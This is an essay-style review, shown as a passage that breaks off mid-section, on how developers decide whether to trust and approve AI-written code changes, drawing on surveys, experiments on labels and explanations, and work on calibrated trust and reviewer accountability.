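# How developers review AI-generated code: deadlines, training and team practice in the forming of trust

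## Code review, trust and what changes when AI writes the code

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a proposed software change before it joins the team's shared code, then approves it, requests changes or rejects it. For decades both the author and the reviewer were people, but the author is now often a coding agent, an AI system that reads a codebase, edits it and can propose changes with limited human direction. Software engineers now spend much of their time deciding whether the agent's work is fit to use.

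Reviewers seldom have the time or means to be certain about a change, so they approve it partly on trust in the code, the tool, the tests or a colleague. Researchers and practitioners disagree about what should earn that trust. Some of the disagreement is about measurable effects, such as what a short deadline does to a reviewer's attention or whether training makes reviewers more accurate. People also use the word "trust" to mean several different things, which causes some of the disagreement.

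### One pull request, from submission to merge

Suppose an online shop has a bug that refunds the full price to customers who paid with a discount code. A developer writes an eleven-line fix in the function that computes refunds, and a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. To get her changes into the shop's codebase, she has to open a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes submitted for checking with a description of what they do.

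Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 139 studies from 2019 and earlier and set out the typical sequence. The author packages the changed code with a description. A person, or a tool that recommends suitable colleagues, picks the reviewers, who are then notified. Each reviewer compares the new version with the old one and comments on particular lines, while other software may flag probable bugs or breaches of the team's coding standards. The reviewer can then accept the change, reject it or send it back for rework. In the refund case, the reviewer asks what happens when a customer keeps two of three discounted items and returns one, which the author had not considered, and sends the change back. The author adds the missing case, and the reviewer accepts the updated code in a second round. The author then merges the change,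 and everyone who later builds on the refund function relies on her eleven lines and the few she added.

In some teams, a maintainer, the developer responsible for a module, must give final approval to every change to it. But the main habits are the same across the open-source case studies in the survey: changes are small, review happens early and quickly, and there are usually two reviewers.

The obvious purpose of code review is to find defects, which was also the main purpose of the older, more formal practice of software inspection, but developers tend to rank it lower. Among the surveys of expected benefits that Davila and Nunes collected, only one put finding defects first. Most put better code first, meaning code that is easier to read and maintain. Developers also expected review to spread knowledge. After the refund review, two people know how partial returns work instead of one,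 and either of them can fix the next problem. One study of continuous review in a single project found that it helped developers understand the code and strengthened their sense of owning it together. Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires and interviews with practitioners, so it describes hopes at least as much as results. Still, it means that a count of defects found measures only part of what a team loses when it reviews code less thoroughly.

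Reviewers reported that their main difficulty was understanding what a change was for and why the author made it. Missing rationale and unfamiliar code were among the frequent causes of confusion. Reviewers coped by learning more about the existing code, or by asking for information or discussing the change outside the review tool, both of which require someone who can answer.

### When a coding agent is the author

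Suppose the shop's developer now gives the same bug to a coding agent. She types one sentence about refunds and discount codes, and a few minutes later the agent opens a pull request that changes 140 lines across six files and passes every test. The reviewer follows the same steps as before but has different information to go on.

The most obvious difference is the quantity of code, and the leading AI laboratories are the extreme case. Anthropic disclosed in an October 2026 securities filing that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. LeMagIT reported the same 90% share from the company's listing documents in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais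 écrit par Claude* (2026). By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research, and people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the production code there, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

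The two percentages don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Anthropic counted who wrote the code, while Google counted whether a person took part in the change, which includes a developer who writes the prompt and corrects the result twice. Neither figure measures how closely anyone read the code before merging it. The 45-fold growth in code is more worrying for reviewers, even if finished releases have grown far less. If review time stayed the same, a reviewer who spent 45 minutes reading a colleague's daily output in 2024 would now have one minute for the same amount of code. Engineers can move hours from writing to reviewing, and software can do some of the reading, but the length of the working day still limits how much people can review.

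In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) expect code review to become a bottleneck, both for this reason and because it is harder to judge whether code is correct when the process behind it is opaque. Theirs is a vision paper, so this is a forecast, but the refund example shows the mechanism. The reviewer notices that the agent has moved the step that rounds amounts to whole cents, and asks why. The developer who wrote the prompt knows what she wanted, but she didn't make the decision about rounding and may not have noticed it. The more of a task an agent completes alone, the more such decisions there are. In *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Huamani reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by August 2026, where "leading" meant doing most of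 a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The agent can generate a reason on request, but that reason may not match what actually produced the code.

An author's track record is also less useful when the author is an AI agent. Developers form opinions of one another through review; two studies in the survey by Davila and Nunes found that it shapes how colleagues judge each other's expertise, and that a poorly made change can affect how reviewers treat the same author later. With a human colleague, this is a rough but usable shortcut. With an agent, the vendor can replace the underlying model while the product keeps its name, and good work on one task may be a poor guide to the next. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), all at Google, describe letting the company's model run unattended for eleven hours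 on a codebase of roughly 205,000 lines with nearly 17,000 unit tests, looking for ways to make the software faster. Two of its optimisations shipped. They cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40% and sped up the loading of the package by 21%. The engineers rejected four others in review. One night's run on a deliberately hard problem proves little about agents in general, but a reviewer who had seen only the two good changes would have had a poor basis for approving the other four without close review.

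Finally, responsibility becomes harder to assign. If the refund fix turns out to be wrong, the fault might lie with the developer who prompted the agent, the reviewer who approved its work or the team whose tests missed the error. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, argue that this uncertainty can make each person feel less exposed while the risk to the organisation stays the same. Bugs surface late and often become somebody else's problem, and the developer who accepted the code may have left the company by then. They also describe "trust laundering", in which developers who have little faith in the AI's output accept it anyway because they believe the tests will catch any errors. In teams with strong norms about who owns which code, they suggest, unclear authorship may instead make people trust AI output less.

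### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Software researchers have studied trust in AI tools mostly without defining it. Baltes and colleagues reviewed 2,670 papers published from 2022 to 2024 in leading software engineering conferences and journals. Fifty-eight mentioned trust in the title or abstract, three of those defined it, and one used an established model of it. Elsewhere in the field, they found that some researchers, including employees of companies that sell coding assistants, equated trust with the rate at which developers accept a tool's suggestions.

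The older literature in psychology and philosophy distinguishes trust, reliance and trustworthiness, which an acceptance rate does not separate. Trust is an attitude, the reviewer's expectation that code or a tool will perform well when the reviewer cannot be certain of it. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving a change without checking it, whatever trust the reviewer reports. Trustworthiness is a property of the code or the tool. Each can occur without the others. A developer with a release due tonight may approve code that she does not trust. People may also trust a system that does not deserve it, as Aleti and colleagues point out, or fail to trust a good one because they cannot see how it works.

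Much of this goes back to a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, who studied trust inside organisations. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. In their model, people judge the other party's ability, goodwill and integrity, and some people trust more readily than others from the start. Lee and See adapted the model to automation in 2004 and added calibration, the idea that matters most for code review. Calibrated trust is high where the code or tool is dependable and low where it is not. People who trust a tool too much misuse it, and people who trust it too little may leave a good tool unused. Lee and See also described resolution, which is how far trust moves when the tool changes. A reviewer's trust has low resolution if it barely shifts when a new model makes half as many errors. Specificity is how finely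 trust distinguishes between situations, and it is high when a reviewer trusts an agent to write tests but not to change payment code.

Philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which is at the right level, from justified trust, which rests on good reasons. Calibration alone misses this distinction because trust can be at the right level by luck. A reviewer who approves everything from an agent that happens to be excellent has well-grounded trust but no justification for it. Conversely, a reviewer who carefully studies a vendor's performance reports and trusts the agent accordingly has justified trust, but it may be at the wrong level if the reports were forged. Some philosophers also hold that trust excludes monitoring, so a person who checks every line is not trusting the author. Others doubt that anybody can trust an AI system at all, since it cannot betray them. One can ask whether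 reviewers approve the right changes without settling either dispute.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

An invented example shows why we cannot answer that question from the approval rate. An agent submits 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and two reviewers independently review them all.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approves, of 80 sound changes | 75 | 68 |
| Approves, of 20 faulty changes | 10 | 17 |
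| Approves in all | 85 | 85 |
| Stops, of 20 faulty changes | 10 | 3 |
| Holds up, of 80 sound changes | 5 | 12 |

Reviewers A and B each approve 85 of 100 changes, but A catches half of the faulty ones, while B catches 15%. The proportion of the defects present that a review finds is called review effectiveness. A approves faulty code 10 times and B 17 times, an error called over-acceptance. Their equal acceptance rates therefore don't show that they trust the agent equally.

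B's reviews filter out faults no better than chance. B approves 68 of 80 sound changes and 17 of 20 faulty ones, which is 85% of each. Approving 85 of the 100 changes at random would also let through 17 faults on average. B's reviewing took time and held up 12 good changes without improving the code that reaches customers. A approves 94% of the sound changes and 50% of the faulty ones, and the gap between those rates is what reviewing contributes. The overall approval rate averages the two, so it doesn't show the gap.

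The table records reliance, not what either reviewer believed. B could have reached the same 85% approval rate by deeply distrusting the agent but being unable to tell good changes from bad, or by not reading past the first twenty.

The approval rate can also change even if reviewers behave the same way. Suppose a better model cut the faulty changes from 20 to 5 in 100, and reviewer A still approved 94% of sound changes and half of the faulty ones. A's approval rate would rise from 85% to about 92%, and the rise would be fully justified. Reviewer B could also reach 92% by checking the old model's code less carefully. A manager could not tell the two cases apart from approval rates alone, and would need to know which changes were faulty. An experimenter can plant faults and keep a list, but a working team often finds out months later, if at all.

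Baltes and colleagues object to treating acceptance rates as a direct measure of trust, but they allow that the rates may serve as a proxy when researchers compare different ways of presenting the same AI suggestions. They also cite a study in which a dashboard of developers' own acceptance rates helped them match their expectations to the tool's ability.

### Four views of what should justify approval

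Reviewer A does better than B, but the table doesn't show how, and opinions on that differ. Some hold that only the reviewer's own understanding of a change can justify approving it. Others would attach an explanation to each change, or a label marking it as AI-generated, so that reviewers can see how far to trust it and where to look more closely. A third group expects teams to develop sound trust through onboarding, shared working practice and discussion. Others argue that people can no longer read everything, so automated checks should do most of the reviewing and people should concentrate on selected changes.

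## The view that a reviewer must understand a change before approving it

On this view, nobody should approve a change until they can say what it does and why that is right. This takes more than reading the code. A reviewer who understands the agent's 140-line refund fix can explain why the rounding step moved and predict, without running the code, how much a customer will get back for returning one of three discounted items. Understanding changes was already reviewers' main difficulty when people wrote all the code, and *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes it as their most important skill.

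### Plausible code and its tests

When a colleague misreads a specification or loses track of a detail, a reviewer who thinks about the problem differently may well notice. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that a language model's faults are harder to spot. The model generates the most probable next pieces of text, so its code looks plausible even where it is wrong. Spinellis adds that AI assistance removes a safeguard that used to be automatic. Without AI assistance, developers can't get far in changing an unfamiliar codebase unless they understand it. An agent delivers a complete change that passes the automated checks, and nothing establishes whether the person approving it has understood it.

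Okuneva's *The AI trust gap* describes a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, in which 61% agreed that AI tools often produce code that "looks correct but isn't reliable". In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 99.1% said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Both figures rely on respondents' memory, and neither comes with a comparable figure for human-written code, which can also contain subtle bugs. They show that developers know the problem well, but not that it has become worse.

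Tests catch some of these faults, but an agent that misreads a requirement can write the same misreading into its tests. Suppose a customer buys three shirts at $10 each with a code that takes $5 off the order, so she pays $25. The shop's policy is to spread the discount evenly, so she should get $8.33 back for returning one shirt. The agent's code instead deducts the whole discount from the first item returned and refunds $5. The agent writes a test that expects $5, which passes. It writes another for a customer who returns all three shirts one at a time, which also passes because $5, $10 and $10 add up to the $25 she paid. These results show only that the code does what the agent intended. To find out whether the agent intended the right thing, the reviewer has to work out a partial refund herself or find a test that somebody wrote from the shop's policy.

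The example counts only against tests that come from the same source as the code. The best survey of reviewers recorded the concern that agents repeat their own errors in their tests, but did not measure how often this happens. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Of the 225 who answered an open question about the difficulty of approving AI-written pull requests, 158 described it as harder than approving human-written ones. Among those 158, 46 (29.1%) described code that looks right but isn't, and 25 (15.8%) mentioned weak or misleading tests and other evidence. The most common complaint, from 64 (40.5%), was that AI-written changes miss the project's context, such as its business rules and undocumented constraints. The refund error is of this kind, because the arithmetic is correct and only somebody who knows the shop's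 policy can see the fault.

### What reviewers say they need before approving

The survey by Rahman and colleagues is the best evidence that reviewers hold this view about AI-written code. The researchers asked most questions twice, once about pull requests from human developers and once about pull requests that an AI system had mostly generated. Because the same people answered both versions, the researchers could count how many changed their answer and in which direction, without the risk that one group happened to contain stricter reviewers. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests and 49.4% had reviewed more than forty.

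| Answers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Enough to approve: own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Enough to approve: tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If unable to verify a part in time: block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |
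| If unable to verify a part in time: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If unable to verify a part in time: approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Among respondents, 64.9% initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted them equally and 10.9% trusted them more. The typical drop was one step on the scale. Neither years of development experience nor years of reviewing predicted the drop, so inexperience doesn't explain the caution.

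Respondents chose the one thing that most often persuades them that they have verified a change enough to approve it. The share who chose their own reasoning through the critical cases rose from 28.5% for human code to 55.2% for AI code, while the share who chose test coverage fell from 41.0% to 23.8%. Forty-four people switched from tests to their own reasoning, and six switched the other way. Each person could give only one answer, so those who switched away from tests may still use them. Another question, about checking difficult logic, allowed several answers, and the share who run or inspect tests was higher for AI code (65.0%) than for human code (52.1%). Respondents apparently use tests more to investigate AI code but less often accept them as sufficient grounds for approval.

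The researchers also asked what respondents would do if part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time. With human code, the most common answer was to ask for specific evidence. With AI code, it was to block the change until somebody resolved the doubt. This fits the view that approval requires understanding, because a reviewer who runs out of time has not yet understood the change.

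Fewer respondents reported mentally simulating difficult logic for AI code (46.2%) than for human code (56.4%), although the share should be higher for AI code if its reviewers depend more on their own reasoning. Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they take, and reasoning about difficult logic had the same average rank for both kinds of code. Some reviewers may instead come to understand AI code by rewriting part of the logic as a check, which 20.5% reported doing for AI code and 11.1% for human code. But many may also hold AI code to a stricter standard in principle while doing much the same work in practice. About half of the respondents (50.2%) named the same grounds for approval for both.

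The survey recorded what reviewers said they do, so it can't show which explanation is right. A reviewer who says she blocks unverified AI code may still approve it on the evening of a release. The paired design may also have influenced the answers, because the human version of each question always came first, on the same page as the AI version, and the introduction made the comparison explicit. Someone who has just said that good tests persuade her to approve human code may feel prompted to answer differently about AI code. Respondents may also have pictured different changes, perhaps a small fix from a colleague for the human question and a sprawling change from a stranger's agent for the AI one. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not claim that AI authorship caused the differences. They point out that many people gave identical answers in both cases, which makes it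 less likely that respondents were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

Not all reviewers aim to understand a change before approving it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 63% compared an agent's output with the requirements, but only 53% focused on understanding the approach behind its changes.

### Who answers for the code

Even if the refund code is correct when it is merged, someone will have to diagnose it when it later fails and revise it when the shop changes its policy. A human author can often help, but an agent's account of its own reasons is unreliable, as *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) also warns. If the developer who prompted the agent didn't study the code, the reviewer is the last person who can understand it before customers depend on it.

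Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, studied how this kind of responsibility arises between people. They interviewed 16 software engineers, who felt accountable for their code because of their reputation, personal standards, professional integrity and pride in their work. They then ran four focus groups with 23 engineers. In the first hour, participants reviewed code as colleagues would. In the second, they discussed ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of them had written. When people reviewed each other's code, responsibility spread from the author to the reviewers. One participant said of approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author". Responsibility did not spread this way when ChatGPT was the reviewer. Participants largely praised the quality of its reviews, but said that they could not hold a model accountable, and one said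 that he would be the only person responsible.

In that study the AI was the reviewer, so the findings apply to coding agents only by analogy. In both situations, review loses one of the two people who would have shared the responsibility. But the author still understands the code when ChatGPT reviews it, while there may be nobody who understands code that an agent wrote. That gives the reviewer a stronger reason to understand it than anything in the focus groups. Even for AI reviewers the evidence is limited, because the focus-group participants came from a marketplace for freelancers and took part in simulated reviews, and the researchers did not measure whether feeling accountable led to better code. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, 2025) found that engineers who worked with an AI reviewer still felt accountable, but to their own professional standards instead of to their peers.

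Reviewers of AI-written code worry about ownership. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 14.6% of respondents chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of a human-written pull request, against 29.3% for an AI-written one. Technical reasons for pausing, such as weak tests, showed no clear difference. Respondents also chose what would most help them review efficiently. For human code, 16.3% chose a statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change, compared with 33.9% for AI code. A named maintenance owner was about equally popular for both (13.8% and 12.6%). Respondents seem to want someone who understands the code, which naming an owner does not guarantee. The researchers call the danger "understanding and ownership debt", which builds up when a team merges code that no one can explain or take responsibility for. This is their interpretation, since they did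 not follow any code after its merge.

However, the accountability argument shows only that somebody should understand the code, and that person need not be the reviewer. If the developer who prompted the agent has worked through the refund cases and can defend them, the shop has someone to turn to, and the reviewer could reasonably check less. A company can also hold someone responsible for code she never understood, although it can't expect her to repair it quickly and correctly. The argument is therefore strongest where faults are urgent and hard to diagnose, as in payments, and weak for a script that the team will delete next month. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said that review tends to be stricter for code on its way to production than for internal or experimental code.

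### What developers do with AI-written code

Many developers fall short of the standard that reviewers describe. In Sonar's survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% said that they always check it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Okuneva suggests that the effort discourages people from checking, since 38% said that AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from an alarming figure. This one is less alarming than it first appears, because the other 52% may include developers who check almost every change. Committing also comes before review, so a colleague may still catch what the developer missed. The survey still illustrates the difference between trust and reliance, since almost everyone had doubts about the code and about half sometimes committed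 it unchecked.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, only 25% of respondents thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. More of them ran the code and looked at the output (73.3%) than mentally traced its logic (66.4%). Half of those with eight to fifteen years of experience read every line, compared with 9.7% to 12.9% in the groups with up to seven years. Respondents who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported subtle bugs more often (a correlation of 0.66). This is consistent with the view that reviewers must understand a change before approving it, but the answers were self-reported, and developers who remember a painful bug may judge their past reading more harshly.

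Records of real reviews are more reliable than recollections, but their evidence is mixed. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined agents' changes to build files, which control how source code becomes a finished program. Reviewers often approved these changes with only the comment "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). That comment doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the code or give any sign that she reasoned through the critical cases.

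*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta, from October to November 2024, of an AI system that generated patches to address reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw more of these patches, apparently because they felt responsible for vetting them before approving the change. Meta did not want the patches to slow review down, and it solved the problem by showing them to the change's author and collapsing them for reviewers, who could still open them. The reviewers had behaved as this view recommends, but Meta treated the extra time as a problem.

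None of this shows whether reviewers make the right decision when they examine a change. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, an experiment with 385 participants. Each participant reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected one proposed revision, an edit that answers a reviewer's comment. On platforms such as GitHub, a developer can accept such an edit with a single click. The researchers varied the complexity of the code (low or high) and the provenance label, which attributed the revision to a person or to an AI system. They also took into account whether the revision was correct. Different participants saw different versions, so unlike the respondents to the paired survey, they had no contrasting version to suggest what the researchers expected.

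Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. There was no statistically supported evidence that the labels affected their decisions or changed the effect of complexity. Singh and colleagues had expected complex code to demand more mental effort and leave reviewers less certain, so that they would rely on shortcuts and on the edit in front of them. The result fits this explanation, but a decision to accept doesn't show whether the reviewer gave up or reasoned carefully and got it wrong.

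The labels made no detectable difference in the experiment, although almost two thirds of the survey's respondents reported lower trust in AI code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) likewise found that disclosing the use of AI did not bias code review. The survey and experiment results may differ because survey respondents had whole pull requests in mind, with their size, missing context and uncertain ownership, whereas participants in the experiment judged a single labeled edit. A small effect could also have escaped detection. Still, the experiment does not support the hope that distrust of AI will by itself make reviewers more careful.

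Reviewers can break the rule that they must understand a change before approving it without proving the rule wrong. It is a bigger problem if they can't tell when they are breaking it. Spinellis, who wants reviewers to be more vigilant, cites what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand the workings of things like sewing machines and can openers. Code that reads smoothly may give reviewers the same false confidence, and Spinellis expects junior programmers to be more at risk. If so, a reviewer who says she understands a change is reporting her confidence, which may be a poor guide to whether she would catch the $5 refund.

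### Smaller changes and more time

A defender of the view can reply that teams should keep the requirement and improve the conditions of review. If complex code overwhelms reviewers, agents should submit smaller and simpler changes. If developers skip checks because the work takes too long, their managers should give them more time.

There is good reason to keep changes small. A controlled experiment done before coding agents became common found that reviewers were more effective at finding defects in smaller changes. Reviewers also want them. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 57.7% said that the size of an AI-written change affects their initial trust, compared with 45.0% for a human-written one. Some of the extra code is probably unnecessary, since 43 of the 158 people who found AI code harder to approve complained of needless complexity, duplication and similar maintenance problems.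 The shop's agent changed 140 lines to fix a bug that a developer had fixed in little more than eleven. If the team sent the change back and asked for a smaller one, the reviewer would have less code to understand and the shop would have less to maintain.

But small changes are not always simple. A six-line edit to code that handles simultaneous payments can be harder to reason about than 200 lines of page layout. Singh and colleagues found their effect by varying complexity. Splitting a change can also hide a fault. If the agent moves the rounding step in one pull request and calculates partial refunds in another, each may look right to a reviewer who doesn't see the two together.

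Reviewing time is harder to supply. Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day for reviewing and needs 40 minutes to work through the critical cases of a typical agent change. She can approve six changes a day. If her team's agents open thirty a day, the team needs five such reviewers to keep up. Halving the size of each change doesn't help if the agents then open sixty. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Reviewers can skip the routine lines and concentrate on the critical cases, but they first have to work out which cases are critical. A team that insists on full understanding would have to limit how much agent code it accepts, and would lose some of the speed it wanted from the agents.

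Extra time also won't help a reviewer who wrongly thinks she understands the change, because she will finish early. She would gain more from testing her understanding, for example by writing down what the shop should refund for one of the three shirts before she looks at the agent's tests. If she writes $8.33 and the code returns $5, either she or the agent has misread the policy. This check takes a couple of minutes and might expose an error that rereading the code would miss.

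Smaller changes and protected reviewing time therefore make sense where a mistake would be serious, and half of the respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* already required additional human review for high-risk changes. But these measures don't make it practical to require full understanding of everything an agent submits. A team that requires it only for changes to payments and access control still has to decide what would justify approving the rest.

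## The view that explanations and labels on each change can guide trust

If reviewers can't examine everything that agents submit, they need a way to tell which changes deserve their time. One proposal is to attach explanations and labels to each change. The agent could add its reasons and assumptions, the tool could display the model's confidence, or a provenance label could show that an AI system wrote the code. Reviewers could then approve well-supported changes quickly and study the doubtful ones.

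### What the reviewer would see

Coding assistants often explain what their code does but not why it suits the project or what the trade-offs were. In *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, Melo (2026) calls for "principled explainability" instead. An agent that says it reorganised a function for readability should also name the duplicated code it removed, the project convention it followed, the tests that protect the function's behaviour and the remaining risk.

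The shop's agent could have attached such an explanation to its 140-line refund fix, stating that the code takes the whole discount off the first item a customer returns, that it assumed this was the shop's policy, and that only its own two tests cover partial refunds. A reviewer who knows the policy would spot the error in seconds, without following the arithmetic through six files. Missing project context was the most common complaint about AI-written changes in the survey by Rahman and colleagues, so such explanations would help with the problem reviewers reported most. But the agent can list only what it identifies as assumptions. If it has misread the policy, it may describe the wrong rule as the shop's own.

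Melo wants developers to trust AI appropriately, not just more, and therefore proposes measuring the time and effort a developer needs to reach an informed decision about a suggestion. Quick approval is a good sign if the change is sound and well explained, but a warning sign if it is faulty. Melo presents these ideas as proposals to test, and the values in the worked example are invented.

Aleti and colleagues propose "evidence-centric inspection", in which developers judge whether they have enough justification to rely on the code, without inspecting all of it. An agent plans, uses tools and revises its work many times, so a full record would overwhelm the reviewer. Tools should therefore condense the record into the main decisions, assumptions and risks, and link the code back to its requirements. Reviewers would also check whether the agent planned sensibly and reported its uncertainty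 honestly. The paper contains no data, and it leaves open the hard problem of who or what should select the evidence. If the agent does, the selection will probably omit mistakes that the agent failed to detect.

The idea predates today's agents. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 developers at a large technology company in the summer of 2022. All had used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types. They had little besides their own experience to help them judge when to trust it. One spent half an hour finding a stray bracket in a long suggestion. Another said it took three good recommendations to build trust and one bad one to lose it.

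The researchers then showed 12 other developers mock-ups of possible aids. One was a dashboard with statistics such as the developer's acceptance rate. Others showed the model's confidence in a whole suggestion or in small pieces of it, or its familiarity with the file. Developers could also be given controls for the kind of help the tool gives. Participants liked much of this, and one said they would look more closely at the pieces marked as uncertain. But another warned that people might accept a suggestion uncritically because of a good score, or reject a valid one because of a bad score. The mock-ups were slides, so Wang and colleagues learned what developers thought of the aids but not whether the aids would improve their decisions.

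### More trust, more agreement or better discrimination

An explanation can affect a reviewer in three ways. It can raise her trust in the code or tool. It can raise her agreement, meaning she accepts the AI's code or follows its advice more often. It can also improve her discrimination, her ability to approve sound changes and stop faulty ones. A team that wants fewer faults without delaying good work needs better discrimination.

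Reviewer B in the earlier example approved 85% of the sound changes and 85% of the faulty ones. If persuasive explanations raised both rates to 95%, B's agreement and probably B's trust would rise, but two more of the 20 faulty changes would reach customers. Explanations might instead help B tell sound changes from faulty ones as well as reviewer A does. But A and B approve the same number of changes overall, so a researcher who counted only approvals would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

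Studies outside code review suggest that explanations can lead people to trust a system when they shouldn't. *Perfection Not Required?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people who learned why an automated system might make errors trusted and relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have. It also cites a study in which people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation if it came with a good reason. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) points to experiments in which explanations raised reliance whether or not the AI was right.

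### Explaining an AI reviewer's recommendation

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested explanations on 34 people who knew Python, about half of them working developers. Each participant reviewed nine real pull requests that OpenAI's GPT-4o had already reviewed. The pull requests came from an open-source collection of algorithms, and each changed fewer than 55 lines.

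For three of the pull requests, participants saw only the model's recommendation to accept or reject. For another three, they also saw its review comments, which averaged 320 words. For the remaining three, they saw all of this plus highlighted fragments of code. Hovering over a fragment opened a further explanation that gave the evidence in the code, the reasoning from it and its effect on the recommendation. After each set of three, participants rated seven statements about the system on a standard trust scale, for example that they could count on it to be correct all the time.

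| Results from Gao and colleagues | Recommendation only | With review comments | With comments and inline explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| Average time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

Participants reported the most trust when they saw the fullest explanations, but they followed the AI most often when they saw only its comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed reasoning makes a recommendation more credible but also gives people more to dispute. Every written response that disagreed with the AI's reasoning or expressed uncertainty about it came from the condition with inline explanations. One participant noticed that the model's argument contradicted its recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change.

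The pattern is tentative. The two conditions with explanations did not differ significantly in trust or agreement after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The clear results were that, compared with a bare recommendation, the fullest explanations produced more trust and comments alone produced more agreement. A programming error also paired some pull requests with some conditions more often than intended, so the code itself may account for part of the difference.

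The AI's recommendation always matched what the open-source project had actually decided, so by that standard every disagreement was a mistake. Participants disagreed in 23 of 102 decisions with inline explanations and in 11 of 102 with comments alone. The lower agreement with inline explanations is not evidence of healthy scepticism, because scepticism could have improved decisions only if some of the recommendations had been wrong. The experiment measured trust and agreement but not whether participants could tell good recommendations from flawed ones, and Gao and colleagues propose a further study that includes flawed recommendations.

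The explanations tested also differ from the kind Melo has in mind. Participants read an AI reviewer's reasons for its verdict on a pull request, which was to reject in five of the nine cases. A coding agent explains its own work, and by submitting a change it has in effect already recommended acceptance. Its explanation therefore gives the reviewer less information about whether the change is sound, and may repeat any misunderstanding that went into the code. The finding that reported trust and actual decisions can change in different ways probably applies to AI-written code too, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

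### Comments in AI-written code

*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) exam ​ines comments in AI-written code, which are notes that explain the code to human readers. The study's 173 participants first spent up to ten minutes solving a short JavaScript problem without help. They then received a solution from ChatGPT, with or without comments, and could use all, part or none of it to improve their own answer. The researchers measured adoption by comparing the final answer with the AI's code, both line by line and in underlying structure.

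Programmers adopted more of the AI's code when it had comments. The researchers found no sign that expertise weakened this effect, though they had expected experts to depend less on comments. Participants' stated attitudes towards AI code generators also did not predict how much code they adopted, which is another reason not to infer reliance from reported trust.

All the AI solutions in this experiment were correct, so adopting more of the code was harmless or helpful. Li and colleagues measured agreement, and their results don't show whether comments would have made a wrong solution equally attractive. They advise toolmakers to include comments to raise adoption, which is good advice only when the code is worth adopting. Earlier research they cite found that even poor comments made code seem easier to read.

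To measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers have to show them both. Kaufman and Murali (2026) did this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at some point in a program and raises an error if it isn't. Participants saw short functions, each with an AI-generated assertion about the function's result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. Some assertions had no comment. Others had a comment that described them accurately, too strictly, too loosely, or too strictly in some respects and too loosely in others.

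The errors could be subtle. In one example from the paper, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given distance. The AI's assertion compares only numbers with different values. Given the list 5, 5, 9 and a distance of 1, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion skips the two fives and raises an error.

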